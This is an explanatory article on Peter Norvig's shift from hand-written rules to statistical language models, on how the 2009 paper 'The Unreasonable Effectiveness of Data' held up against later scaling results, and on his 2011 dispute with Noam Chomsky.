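# Peter Norvig's move to statistical AI and his 2011 exchange with Noam Chomsky

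## Why did Norvig give up hand-written rules?

Peter Norvig is an American computer scientist who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first edition 1995) with Stuart Russell. It is the most widely used textbook in the field. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1985, headed the computational sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center, and joined Google in 2001, where he became director of research. For about 14 years he tried to make computers handle language by writing rules for them. He then switched to models whose parameters are estimated from data, and has publicly argued for that approach ever since.

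The argument put Norvig at odds with Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist whose work has shaped the study of grammar since the 1950s. At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky belittled statistical work on language, and Norvig answered him in an essay. Their exchange mixes two questions: whether training on large amounts of data produces capable systems, and whether such systems explain human language. Norvig's change of mind mostly concerned the first question, because he was trying to get programs to work.

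### Programs made of rules

When Norvig started graduate school in 1980, he and his colleagues treated text processing as a linguistics problem, he recalled in an interview for Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*. They would work out the language's syntax, define the words and describe how the words relate to each other. They thought they knew how to do that, but they worried about everything else that goes on in a reader's head.

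This was symbolic AI, in which programs apply rules written by people to symbols such as words and logical statements. It fit well with Chomsky's generative grammar in linguistics, which aimed to describe a language by explicit rules that produce all and only its grammatical sentences.

Norvig's *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming* (1992) surveys symbolic AI through working code in 946 pages. In the preface, he compares it to a university great books course, but with "the great programs" instead of books, and says he chose the programs because they were representative, not because they were the best. None of the 25 chapters is about machine learning.

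The simplest of the language programs is ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in the 1960s. Norvig's short version, *eliza1.lisp* (1991), has seven rules, each of which pairs a pattern with one or more stock replies. When the user types "i want to test this program", the program tries each pattern in order until one fits. The pattern for "hello" fails. The next one accepts any words, then "I want", then any words, so it fits, and the program stores "to test this program". It swaps first and second person in the stored words ("I" becomes "you", "am" becomes "are"), which changes nothing in this case. Then it picks one of three replies at random and inserts the stored words to produce, for example, "What would it mean if you got to test this program". None of these steps uses the meaning of "want" or "test". In Norvig's sample session, the program also answers "i felt like it" with "What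 other feelings do you have?", because the pattern checks only for the words "I felt".

STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote for his doctorate in 1964, uses the same trick for something more impressive, solving algebra problems stated in English. O'Reilly's online edition of the *STUDENT* chapter opens with a typical problem, worded as one long "if ... then" question. Tom runs 45 advertisements, and his customers number twice the square of 20% of that figure, so how many customers does he get? Norvig's version, *student.lisp* (1991), drops words like "the" and "of", splits the sentence at "if", "then" and the commas, and rewrites each piece. "X is Y" becomes an equation, "twice X" becomes 2 × X, and "square X" becomes X × X. The result is customers = 2 × (0.2 × advertisements)² and advertisements = 45, which gives 2 × 9² = 162 customers. But the program names each unknown after the first word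 left in its phrase, so if the problem also included a rival named Mary, it would treat "customers Tom gets" and "customers Mary gets" as the same unknown.

The chapters on English grammar are closer to what linguists do. In *Introduction to Natural Language*, chapter 19 of the book, Norvig writes rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase" and builds a parser, a program that works back from a sentence to the tree of rules that could have produced it. The parser returns two trees for "The man hit the table with the ball", one in which the man uses the ball to hit the table and one in which the ball is on or near the table. As Norvig adds more copies of "with the ball", the number of trees grows from 1 without the phrase to 2 with one copy, 5 with two, 132 with five and 4,862 with eight. He cut the parsing time for one test sentence from 33 seconds to 0.13 by storing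 intermediate results, but this didn't help the parser choose among 4,862 analyses that the grammar accepts equally. Norvig writes in the same chapter that the meaning of an expression depends on factors that "can never be quite spelled out completely".

### Doubts in the 1992 book

One remedy was to have the parser rank its trees. In *syntax3.lisp* (1991), a later version of the parser, each grammar rule can have a score, so the program can rank one reading above another without ruling the other out. The programmer still had to supply the scores.

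Medicine posed a similar problem. Chapter 16, *Expert Systems*, rebuilds MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe wrote in 1974 to prescribe antibiotics for blood infections. An expert system of this kind applies rules that programmers draw out of human specialists, and MYCIN had about 400 of them. One reads roughly: if the culture comes from the blood, the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a staining test), and the patient has serious burns, then the organism is *Pseudomonas*, with certainty 0.4. That last number is a certainty factor. It runs from −1 for false through 0 for unknown to +1 for true. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors A and B, the program combines them as

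A + B − AB.

Two rules of certainty 0.6 therefore give 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84. That is reasonable if the rules draw on independent evidence. If both rest on the same laboratory result, the certainty should stay at 0.6, but the formula cannot account for the shared evidence. Norvig illustrates this with an exercise in which a tabloid reports that Elvis is alive and you give the headline a certainty of 0.01. Under the formula, you need to see 298 more copies of the same newspaper to become 95% certain.

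In Norvig's account, researchers largely set probability aside in the mid-1970s because Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan argued that it required too many conditional probabilities (the probability of one thing given another) and that people estimate these badly. Norvig agrees that people estimate them badly, and gives the example of a disease that strikes 1 person in 10,000 and a test with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100. Someone who tests positive may well despair, but among 10,000 people the test produces about 100 false alarms and one true positive, so the chance of having the disease is about 1 in 101. Certainty factors had also worked in practice, since MYCIN did as well as expert doctors, and Norvig thought that carefully separated rules usually avoided the trouble. Even so, he calls probability theory the only formalism that leads to rational behaviour, in the sense of winning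 the most from a series of bets. He praises a 1988 book in which the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to combine probabilities efficiently, provided that the network of dependencies has no loops. He predicts that reasoning under uncertainty in the 1990s will rely increasingly on probability.

Five years later, Norvig (1997) wrote a retrospective on the book, which he updated in 2002. Its 52 lessons include that probabilities provide "a more solid foundation" than certainty factors (he cites page 534) and that ranking competing interpretations is often easier than strictly ruling them in or out (page 670). Norvig doesn't seem to be reading these views into the book after changing sides. Its chapter on expert systems already makes the case for probability, and its scored parser already ranks interpretations. However, the book gives no way to get these probabilities and scores from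 data.

### The switch

Norvig described his move to probabilistic methods in the 2011 essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He had spent about 14 years trying to get language models to work with logical rules before he began to adopt them. He credits Eugene Charniak, a pioneer of statistical language processing; Pearl, "for probability in general"; and colleagues who had switched early, such as Dekai Wu. He writes that he saw everyone around him making the same change and "didn't see anyone going in the other direction."

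Norvig cautions that a majority can be wrong, and his account relies on his memory of the people he knew. But he quotes the linguist Steven Abney, who wrote in 1996 that statistical methods had gone in ten years from virtually unknown in computational linguistics to "a fundamental given". So the shift was real and extended beyond Norvig's circle. It is decent evidence that the new tools worked better, since the people who switched had put years into the old ones.

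Norvig does not say when he changed his approach. Fourteen years from the start of graduate school in 1980 would be about 1994, but that date is an inference, and the change may have begun a little sooner. His CV lists a 1993 report on a workshop called "Probabilistic Approaches to Natural Language", which he wrote with Charniak and two others. Three of his papers from 1987 and 1988 have "ambiguity" or "ambiguous" in their titles. One of them, *Multiple Simultaneous Interpretations of Ambiguous Sentences* (1988), starts from the common strategy of the time, which was to derive a set of parse trees with syntactic rules and then apply semantic rules to the trees. Someone doing this work could plausibly have become dissatisfied with rules that produced too many interpretations, though Norvig does not single this out as a reason.

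In a later interview, Gradient Dissent's *Peter Norvig, Google's Director of Research*, Norvig blames logic that allows only true and false. Such logic works for triangles, because their properties follow from an exact definition. It fails for a self-driving car whose rule begins "if there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk", because the car has only a cloud of points from its sensors, which may or may not be a pedestrian, and every sidewalk is different. Norvig thinks his generation was too taken with the elegance of logical inference. He still wants AI systems to use reasoning, in combination with pattern recognition.

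Norvig had tried learning from data well before the 1990s, according to the same interview. In 1981, he thinks, Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for his work on neural networks, came to Berkeley to talk about them. A neural network is a web of simple units whose connection strengths the computer adjusts from examples. Norvig and his fellow students built one from scratch. It learned exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and then something slightly harder. When they gave it a real problem, it ran overnight and did not converge, meaning that the adjustments never settled on a solution. It still hadn't converged after another day, so they went back to their knowledge-based systems. Norvig says it would probably have converged in five seconds with today's computing power, though that guess is impossible to check. He had given up learning from examples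 because he couldn't get it to work, which is the same sort of reason he later gave up rules.

### Counts in place of rules

The newer method starts with a corpus, a large body of text or speech collected for study or for training a model. A trained model, which Norvig also calls a statistical model, has numerical values, or parameters, set from data. A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to outcomes rather than giving a single answer. A model can be trained without being probabilistic, or probabilistic without being trained, though most language models are both and people often confuse the terms. Newton's law of gravitation is a trained model by Norvig's definition because experiments set its constant, but it gives exact forces rather than probabilities. A model that gives each face of a die a one-in-six chance is probabilistic but not trained, because building it requires no data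 from rolls.

Norvig wrote a compact example of the method on a plane, and published it as *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007). Someone types a word w, and the program must find the correction c that the person most probably meant. By Bayes' theorem, a standard result about conditional probabilities, that is the c with the largest value of

P(c) × P(w | c).

P(c) is how common the word c is in English, and P(w | c) is the probability that someone who means c will type w. Norvig's example is "thew", which could be "thaw" with one wrong letter or "the" with an extra one. "The" makes up about 7% of English text, so P(the) = 0.07. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a typist who means "the" types "thew" once in 100,000 times. The product for "the" is then 0.07 × 0.00001 = 0.0000007. If "thaw" makes up 5 words in a million and is mistyped as "thew" once in 1,000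 times, its product is 0.000005 × 0.001 = 0.000000005. "The" is therefore 140 times more likely to be the intended word, even though a typist who means "thaw" is 100 times more likely to type "thew" than one who means "the".

Norvig estimated P(c) by counting words in a corpus of about 1.1 million words. He had no data on typing errors and no internet connection, so for P(w | c) he used a crude hand-written rule that ranks every known word one edit away from the typed word above every known word two edits away. An edit adds, drops or changes one letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. The rule turns "adres" into "acres" instead of "address". He had hoped for 80 or 90% accuracy, but the program corrected 75% of the 270 misspellings he used during development and 68% of the 400 he had set aside for the final test.

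The corrector is weak evidence that statistics work better than rules, because Norvig ran no rule-based rival on the same words and his own result fell short. But it shows that he now responded to failure mainly by looking for more data. About a third of the errors in the final test involved words that never occur in his corpus, and for those he suggests collecting more text and adding a little knowledge of English word endings. For "adres", he considers writing better rules by intuition but prefers to gather a corpus of spelling errors, of at least a billion characters, and count. For "They where going", where each word is correct by itself, he turns to Google's counts of word sequences up to five words long, taken from a corpus of a trillion words. Norvig was by then working at Google, which could supply data on this scale, and two years later he and two colleagues there made the general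 case for using it in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data".

An n-gram model uses counts of word sequences to predict the next word from the few words before it. Suppose a corpus has three sentences: "the dog ran", "the dog slept" and "the cat ran". "The" occurs three times, twice before "dog" and once before "cat", so a model that looks back one word gives "dog" a probability of 2/3 after "the". It gives "slept" a probability of zero after "cat", which rules out "the cat slept", a good sentence that isn't in the corpus. Norvig's corrector has the same defect with single words, giving "unmentioned" a probability of zero. Smoothing fixes this by adjusting the counts so that sequences missing from the corpus still get a probability above zero. The simplest way is to add one to every count. The corpus has five different words, so the counts after "cat" become 2 for "ran" and 1 for each of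 the other four, and "slept" now has a probability of 1/6.

A person could fill in the table of probabilities by hand for a vocabulary of five words. But Norvig calculates that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that looks back two words needs a quadrillion entries. The only feasible way to fill them in is to count word sequences in what people have written and estimate values for the sequences that don't appear.

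## Did "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" foresee the scaling of deep learning?

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" partly foresaw the scaling of deep learning. Norvig and two Google colleagues saw in 2009 that enormous amounts of ordinary text would improve language technology more than hand-written rules or hand-labelled examples would. But they expected large tables of word counts to make the best use of that text. Their article never mentions neural networks, which turned out to use it far better.

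### The case for more data

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) compares two corpora. The Brown Corpus, from the 1960s, has a million words of English, with hand-corrected part-of-speech tags. The other has a trillion words of web text, and Google released counts of its word sequences in 2006. Nobody had cleaned the pages, so the counts include misspellings and broken sentences. Halevy and colleagues think the size outweighs these faults, because a corpus a million times larger captures even rare things that people write. A phrase that people use once in 100 million words is probably missing from the Brown Corpus, but should occur about 10,000 times in Google's.

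"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also notes that the field's biggest successes were speech recognition and machine translation, which are much harder than, say, sorting documents by topic. It argues that these tasks succeeded because people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons. The European Union and news agencies need translations, and broadcasters need captions, so huge numbers of inputs already exist alongside the right outputs. Hardly anyone needs a diagram of a sentence's grammar, so researchers who want a corpus of parsed sentences have to pay skilled people, who work slowly and often disagree.

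Translation systems used this data much as Norvig's spelling corrector used word counts. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), describes a system that translates a French sentence f by looking for the English sentence e with the largest value of P(e) × P(f | e). Estimating P(f | e) requires texts that exist in both languages, but P(e) is just how probable e is as English, so any English text helps to estimate it.

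The article's most striking example is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object, such as a car, from a photograph and fills the hole with pixels from other pictures. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions. Halevy and colleagues suspect that many tasks have a threshold like this. The number of possible two-megabyte photographs is 256 to the power of two million, but people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples may cover nearly everything that matters. One experiment is thin support for such a broad claim, and small errors matter more in language than in photographs. Sky from another picture can fill a hole in a photograph, but one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

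Halevy and colleagues also had doubts about the Semantic Web, a plan to publish web data in formal languages that software could process without AI. These languages need ontologies, which are agreed definitions of kinds of things and the relations between them. Project Halo had encoded a chemistry textbook in this way for $10,000 a page. At that rate, a trillion web pages would cost $10 quadrillion. Even a finished ontology wouldn't settle what "HP" means, since "HP" probably means Helmerich & Payne in a column of stock tickers and Hewlett-Packard in a list of big technology companies. They suggested learning such meanings from tables people have already put on the web. If "Company" and "Company Name" rarely appear in the same table but always with the same other column headings, they may well be synonyms.

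The cost argument has held up for the web as a whole, but it doesn't make hand-built structure useless. The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a blog post on the reactions to the article, relays the complaint that Google itself depended on structure made by people, namely the links between pages. In 2012 Google launched the Knowledge Graph, a database that Amit Singhal described in *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* as holding more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts about them.

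### Two earlier experiments

The best early evidence for the article's view of data came from Microsoft. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The task is convenient because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Researchers had previously used at most a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion, and tested the programs on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Each tenfold increase in training text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words.

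A companion paper by Banko and Brill, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on 1 million. One program did little more than count which word had appeared most often between the same two neighbours. With 10 million words, it beat every rival trained on 1 million. Halevy and colleagues later described the same pattern, writing that simple models with a lot of data "trump more elaborate models based on less data".

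But the same simple program was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. More data could make up for a crude method, but the better methods did better once every program had that data. Banko and Brill also examined the mistakes that one of the stronger programs made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to informative words it had never seen in training, which more text might fix. Another 42% came from contexts like "It's like you're king of the hill", where the nearby words that the program looked at didn't settle the answer. More text alone would not fix those errors, because the program also needed a better representation of the sentence.

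Google ran a larger test with translation. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, built n-gram models from up to 2 trillion words. (Their "large language models" were tables of counts, not neural networks.) Careful smoothing was slow at this size, so they used a crude rule that they named "stupid backoff". The score S of a word w after some context is

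S(w | context) = count(context followed by w) / count(context)

if the sequence occurs in the corpus. Otherwise the program drops the first word of the context and applies a penalty:

S(w | context) = 0.4 × S(w | shorter context).

When no context remains, the score is the word's share of the whole corpus. In the earlier corpus of "the dog ran", "the dog slept" and "the cat ran", "cat slept" never occurs. The program therefore falls back on the share of "slept", which is one word in nine, and scores it 0.4 × 1/9, or about 0.04. "Ran" scores 1 after "cat" because it follows "cat" every time. The scores of all five words in the vocabulary add up to 1.31, so they can't be probabilities, but they were good enough for the translation program, which only has to rank sentences. Brants and colleagues found that stupid backoff came close to the best smoothing method as the corpus grew, and that translations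 were still improving at the largest sizes they tried.

### How the claims fared

| Claim in 2009 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Plentiful unlabelled data beats scarce annotation | Right for most of training, but a little annotation still adds a lot |
| Simple models with more data beat elaborate ones with less | Often right, but better models win once both have the data |
| Memorising beats general rules | Right about hand-written rules, wrong about patterns that networks learn |
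| Nonparametric models are better for large data | Mostly wrong |
| Abstract representations without counterparts in language lose information | Wrong |
| A billion or so examples are enough for many tasks | Plausible for narrow tasks, far too low for general language models |
| Hand-built ontologies cost too much | Right for the web as a whole |

The most serious mistake was the claim about representations. Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to trust that language already has words for the important concepts, and to tie those words together instead of inventing new abstractions. A neural network instead forms its own learned representation of each word during training, as a long list of numbers, most of which have no name in English. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. In the three-sentence corpus, "cat" and "dog" both follow "the" and precede "ran", so a network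 can give them similar numbers and infer that cats might sleep too. A table of counts treats the two words as unrelated, so it has to rely on how common "slept" is.

The idea wasn't new in 2009. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had built such a network in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). On a standard measure of prediction error, it beat the best n-gram model by about 24% on the Brown Corpus, but by only about 8% on a larger corpus of news. Someone at Google, with a trillion words to count, could reasonably have guessed that the advantage would keep shrinking as the data grew. "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" came close to the idea in its method of matching column headings by the other headings that appeared with them.

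Norvig has since changed his mind on this point, at least in effect. He told Gradient Dissent in 2020 that deep learning is really about inventing representations, and that people don't quite understand what they are. His example was a very good Go player who couldn't beat the program AlphaGo even when it wasn't looking ahead. Norvig reasoned that to play that well without search, the program must have some abstract representation of a good move.

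Memorising text still has some value. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, in *Infini-gram* (2024), extended n-gram counting to a corpus of 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their program finds the longest run of preceding text that also occurs somewhere in the corpus, and checks what came next there. It picked the right next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a conventional model limited to five-token sequences. Combining its predictions with those of a neural network made the network more accurate. However, Liu and colleagues warn that the program can produce irrelevant tokens when generating text, and they don't consider it ready to replace neural models. This suggests that storing phrases is not enough, even with 5 trillion tokens.

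A parametric model has a fixed number of parameters, such as the slope and height of a straight line. A nonparametric model grows with the data, often by keeping the examples and comparing each new case with the nearest ones. Norvig argues in *All we want are the facts, ma'am* that nonparametric models may suit messy domains, such as human behaviour, where no simple equation holds but data points are dense. Large language models are parametric, since their developers fix the number of parameters before training. But they have billions of parameters, and developers add more as they gather more data, so the models can still capture the detail that Norvig worried a simple equation would miss.

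He wrote that page to correct a much more extreme view that Chris Anderson had attributed to him in *Wired* in June 2008. Anderson quoted him as saying that all models are wrong and that "increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig replied, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." He had already told the magazine's fact-checkers that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, it may be better to have a computer learn one quickly from data than to have a person derive one laboriously. Even a prediction from 1,000 coin flips assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin. So the 2009 article was about where models should come from, and Norvig never claimed that data made models unnecessary.

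Banko and Brill found unlabelled data useful, but not a substitute for correct labels. They started with a million labelled words, had ten versions of a program label new text, and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the program worked through 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million because the selection of easy cases skewed the training data. Accuracy reached 98.8% with correct labels for the full billion words.

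Chen Sun and colleagues found a similar balance in vision, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They trained networks on 300 million images labelled by software, with about 20% of the labels wrong. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, as it had for Banko and Brill, though only larger networks got the full benefit. Adding these images to the usual million or so hand-labelled ones raised the score from 34.3 to 37.4 on a test of finding objects in images. The networks still needed hand-labelled images to learn that task.

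Language models avoid most of the labelling problem because the next word in any text serves as the label. Human judgments are still valuable. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it further on human demonstrations and ratings. They found that people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

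### What doubling the data gains

Researchers have since put numbers on the value of data. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and computing power grow. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that when data is the only thing holding a network back, the loss L depends on the number of training tokens D:

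L(D) = (c / D)^0.095,

where c is a constant. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or 0.936, a reduction of 6.4%. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data. This formula can't hold forever, because it sends the loss to zero, and nobody can predict every word that a person will write.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). With N for the number of parameters, their formula is

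L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The floor of 1.69 is the predicted loss for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling the data cuts the last term by 18% but lowers the total only to 1.91, a 1.5% reduction. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the fit. With their corrected numbers, the same doubling lowers the loss by a little under 1%.

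These gains look tiny, but they are steady, and they were enough to overturn the standard advice on scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. To test this, they compared Chinchilla with Gopher, which had used about the same computing power but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every test. Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), traced the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted computation and to details of how it trained its smaller models.

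Chinchilla's victory is the best support that neural networks have given to the article's view that a smaller model with more data can beat a larger one with less. It counts against the idea that a billion examples are enough, since the curve was still falling at more than a thousand times as many tokens. (A token is a much smaller thing than a photograph, so the comparison is rough.)

### Data beside computing power and reinforcement learning

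Norvig told Gradient Dissent that he didn't know if he would take the article back. He thought it had promoted a point of view that was important at the time, but that people also needed to hear that "data isn't everything". Recordings of private conversations, for example, can be a liability for the company that stores them, and a phone may need a small model that gives up a little accuracy to save power. Asked why neural networks had suddenly begun to work, he said that Hinton had been trying the same thing for 30 years, and gave most of the credit to computing power and some to large image collections and better algorithms.

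Another source of improvement is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A well-documented early case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started with a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Without any worked solutions from people, one version's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model produced its own training examples by attempting the problems. Such training needs a supply of tasks with reliable checks, which is a little like the 2009 article's explanation of why translation came first. But the model had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, so reinforcement learning has added to that data without replacing it.

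The article also didn't anticipate how general the resulting systems would be. Halevy and colleagues considered one task at a time, each with a suitable corpus. By 2023 Norvig was writing about single models that could do many tasks, including some their designers hadn't thought of. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. They emphasize the models' ability to learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. For instance, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some.

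Marcus (2023) rejected the claim within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had a good case that the models of the time were broad, but they admit that those models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, so much of the dispute is over whether "general" means broad or also reliable.

In an interview that Digital Disruption published in November 2025, Norvig called the gains from more data, more processing power and a few clever algorithms "certainly unanticipated by me". He had expected that researchers would first need to learn much more about how thinking works. Instead, he said, they built something close to a blank slate that could pay attention and learn, and fed it billions of words.

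## What did Chomsky object to in 2011, and how well did Norvig answer?

Chomsky objected to treating a close statistical match to data as a scientific success. Norvig showed that several of Chomsky's older arguments against probability in linguistics fail, but he did not show that the statistical models of 2011 explained how people know or learn a language.

### The question at MIT

The exchange began on 3 May 2011, at a panel for MIT's 150th anniversary. According to the transcript in MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, the moderator, psychologist Steven Pinker, questioned Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He said that artificial intelligence and cognitive science seemed to be turning to probabilities learned from huge amounts of experience, while classic work such as generative grammar had made little use of them. He asked Chomsky what this change implied.

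Chomsky replied that statistical models of language had had "some successes, but a lot of failures". The successes he knew of combined statistics with universal grammar, the inborn, language-specific knowledge or constraints that he believes all humans share. His example was how children pick words out of continuous speech. In 1955 he had assumed they could do it by tracking how well each sound predicts the next. In "pretty baby", "pre" makes "tty" likely, but almost anything can follow "pretty", so a drop in predictability should mark the end of a word. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, found that in English this method basically yields syllables. It works much better with the constraint that each word has one peak of stress. This is good evidence that a learner needs the right assumptions, though a constraint on stress falls far short of a theory of syntax.

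Chomsky then turned to work that ignores the structure of language. He said it succeeds only at "approximating unanalyzed data", which he thought was a new notion of success in the history of science. He argued that someone could film bees swarming, run statistics on the videos and predict the next swarm better than bee scientists. The scientists wouldn't care, because they want to know how bees communicate, and they design experiments to find out. Someone who filmed the view from Chomsky's office window could likewise predict what would happen outside better than any physicist, without learning any physics. Pinker ended the session right after this answer, so Minsky never gave his own and nobody challenged Chomsky's.

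### Norvig's reply and its revisions

*Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (Liberman, 2011) records that Norvig first responded to a short summary in *Technology Review*. Mark Liberman is a linguist who once studied with Chomsky. Barbara Partee, another panelist, told Liberman she was fairly sure Norvig had been in the audience, so Norvig may have heard the whole answer.

Norvig's current page quotes the transcript instead, but it runs "a lot of failures" straight into "There is a notion of success". Chomsky spoke more than 400 words between those two sentences, including the whole word-boundary example. Norvig doesn't mark the gap with an ellipsis, although he uses one for a much shorter cut in the next sentence. A reader can't tell that Chomsky had just praised some statistical work.

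Norvig answers five claims, which he wrote himself as a reconstruction of Chomsky's views.

| Claim Norvig attributes to Chomsky | Did Chomsky make it on the panel? | Norvig's short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science | Roughly | It is evidence, but not proof, of a good scientific model |
| Modelling facts accurately is just butterfly collecting | Roughly, with bees | Science needs both facts and theories |
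| Statistical models are incomprehensible | No | People can learn from where a model succeeds and fails |
| People don't choose words by looking up probabilities | No | True, but there are richer probabilistic models |
| Statistical models provably can't learn language, so it must be innate | No | The proof has nothing to do with children |

Liberman thought the reconstruction was mostly accurate, based on his conversations with Chomsky and a 2010 lecture in which Chomsky had already used the bee example. Norvig was therefore responding to views Chomsky had expressed throughout his career, and much of his essay concerns what Chomsky wrote between 1957 and 1991.

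The essay has also become milder. In a copy printed in January 2019, Norvig wrote that Chomsky was "wrong to push the needle so far towards theory over facts", and that human language learning was "much more likely" to involve something like statistical inference. In the current version, the first remark is gone, and Norvig writes only that the innate ability to learn language "certainly could" use statistical learning. He has made one claim stronger, and now calls statistical models "overwhelmingly dominant" in language technology instead of "dominant".

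Chomsky does not seem to have replied to Norvig directly. He had an obvious opportunity in an interview with Yarden Katz (2012) in *The Atlantic*, *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. Katz describes Norvig's essay in his introduction, but neither he nor Chomsky mentions it in the conversation, although Chomsky restates his own view at length.

### Agreement at a distance

Chomsky's oldest argument is against n-gram models, a kind of Markov chain. Norvig illustrates it with "I never, ever, ever, ever fiddle around in any way with electrical equipment". If the subject is "she", the verb must be "fiddles", however many "evers" come before it. If a model predicts each word from the previous four, then after four "evers" it has the same context whether the sentence began with "I" or "she", so it must give "fiddles" the same probability in both cases. A model that uses the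 previous ten words has the same problem after ten "evers".

Norvig accepts this argument, but it only rules out models that store nothing except the last few words. A probabilistic context-free grammar puts probabilities on rules of grammar instead. One rule might build a sentence from a singular subject and a singular verb phrase with probability 0.7, and another from a plural subject and a plural verb phrase with probability 0.3. The same rule sets the form of both subject and verb, so the number of words between them doesn't matter. Norvig adds that every yes-or-no grammar is a probabilistic model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so probabilistic models can't be less expressive than the grammars Chomsky prefers.

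That is true, but a scientific theory can be too expressive. Chomsky wants to know why human languages take some forms and not others, and a model that fits both equally well can't explain why. He gave Katz the example "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim". "Instinctively" modifies "swim", though "fly" is closer and picking the nearest verb would be an easier rule. According to Chomsky, no language uses the easier rule and infants never try it. A probabilistic grammar can describe the harder rule, but the probabilities don't explain why infants prefer it.

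### Sentences nobody has said before

In 1969 Chomsky called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. As Norvig understands the argument, any new sentence would have a probability of zero, yet people produce new sentences all the time. Smoothing solves this problem by giving unseen sentences a nonzero probability. Chomsky made a different complaint to Katz: "you can get a number if you want, but it doesn't mean anything."

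The best test of whether the number means anything is a pair of sentences Chomsky published in 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He wrote that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in an English speaker's experience, but that only the first is grammatical. His claim about the parts is wrong if pairs of words count, since Norvig found earlier examples in print, such as "Ideas sleep in books" from 1912.

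Fernando Pereira, later Norvig's co-author on "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", trained a model on newspaper text and found the first sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the second. His model sorted words into classes that it learned from the text. Saul and Pereira (1997), in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*, give the formula for a model of this type:

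P(next word | current word) = Σ P(class | current word) × P(next word | class),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word from the class of "green", "red" and "old" follows "colorless" 20% of the time, and that "green" accounts for 1% of that class. This class alone then gives "green" a probability of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 after "colorless", even if the two words never appear together in the corpus.

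Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model that had no word classes and used add-one smoothing. He trained it on books from 1800 to 1954, so that they couldn't contain Chomsky's sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000. The ratios are so large because the probabilities multiply along the sentence. If the four pairs of neighbouring words account for the whole difference, each pair in the grammatical sentence needs to be only about 21 times more probable than its counterpart to give Pereira's ratio, and 10 times to give Norvig's. A model could reach these ratios by learning that adjectives usually come before nouns and nouns before verbs.

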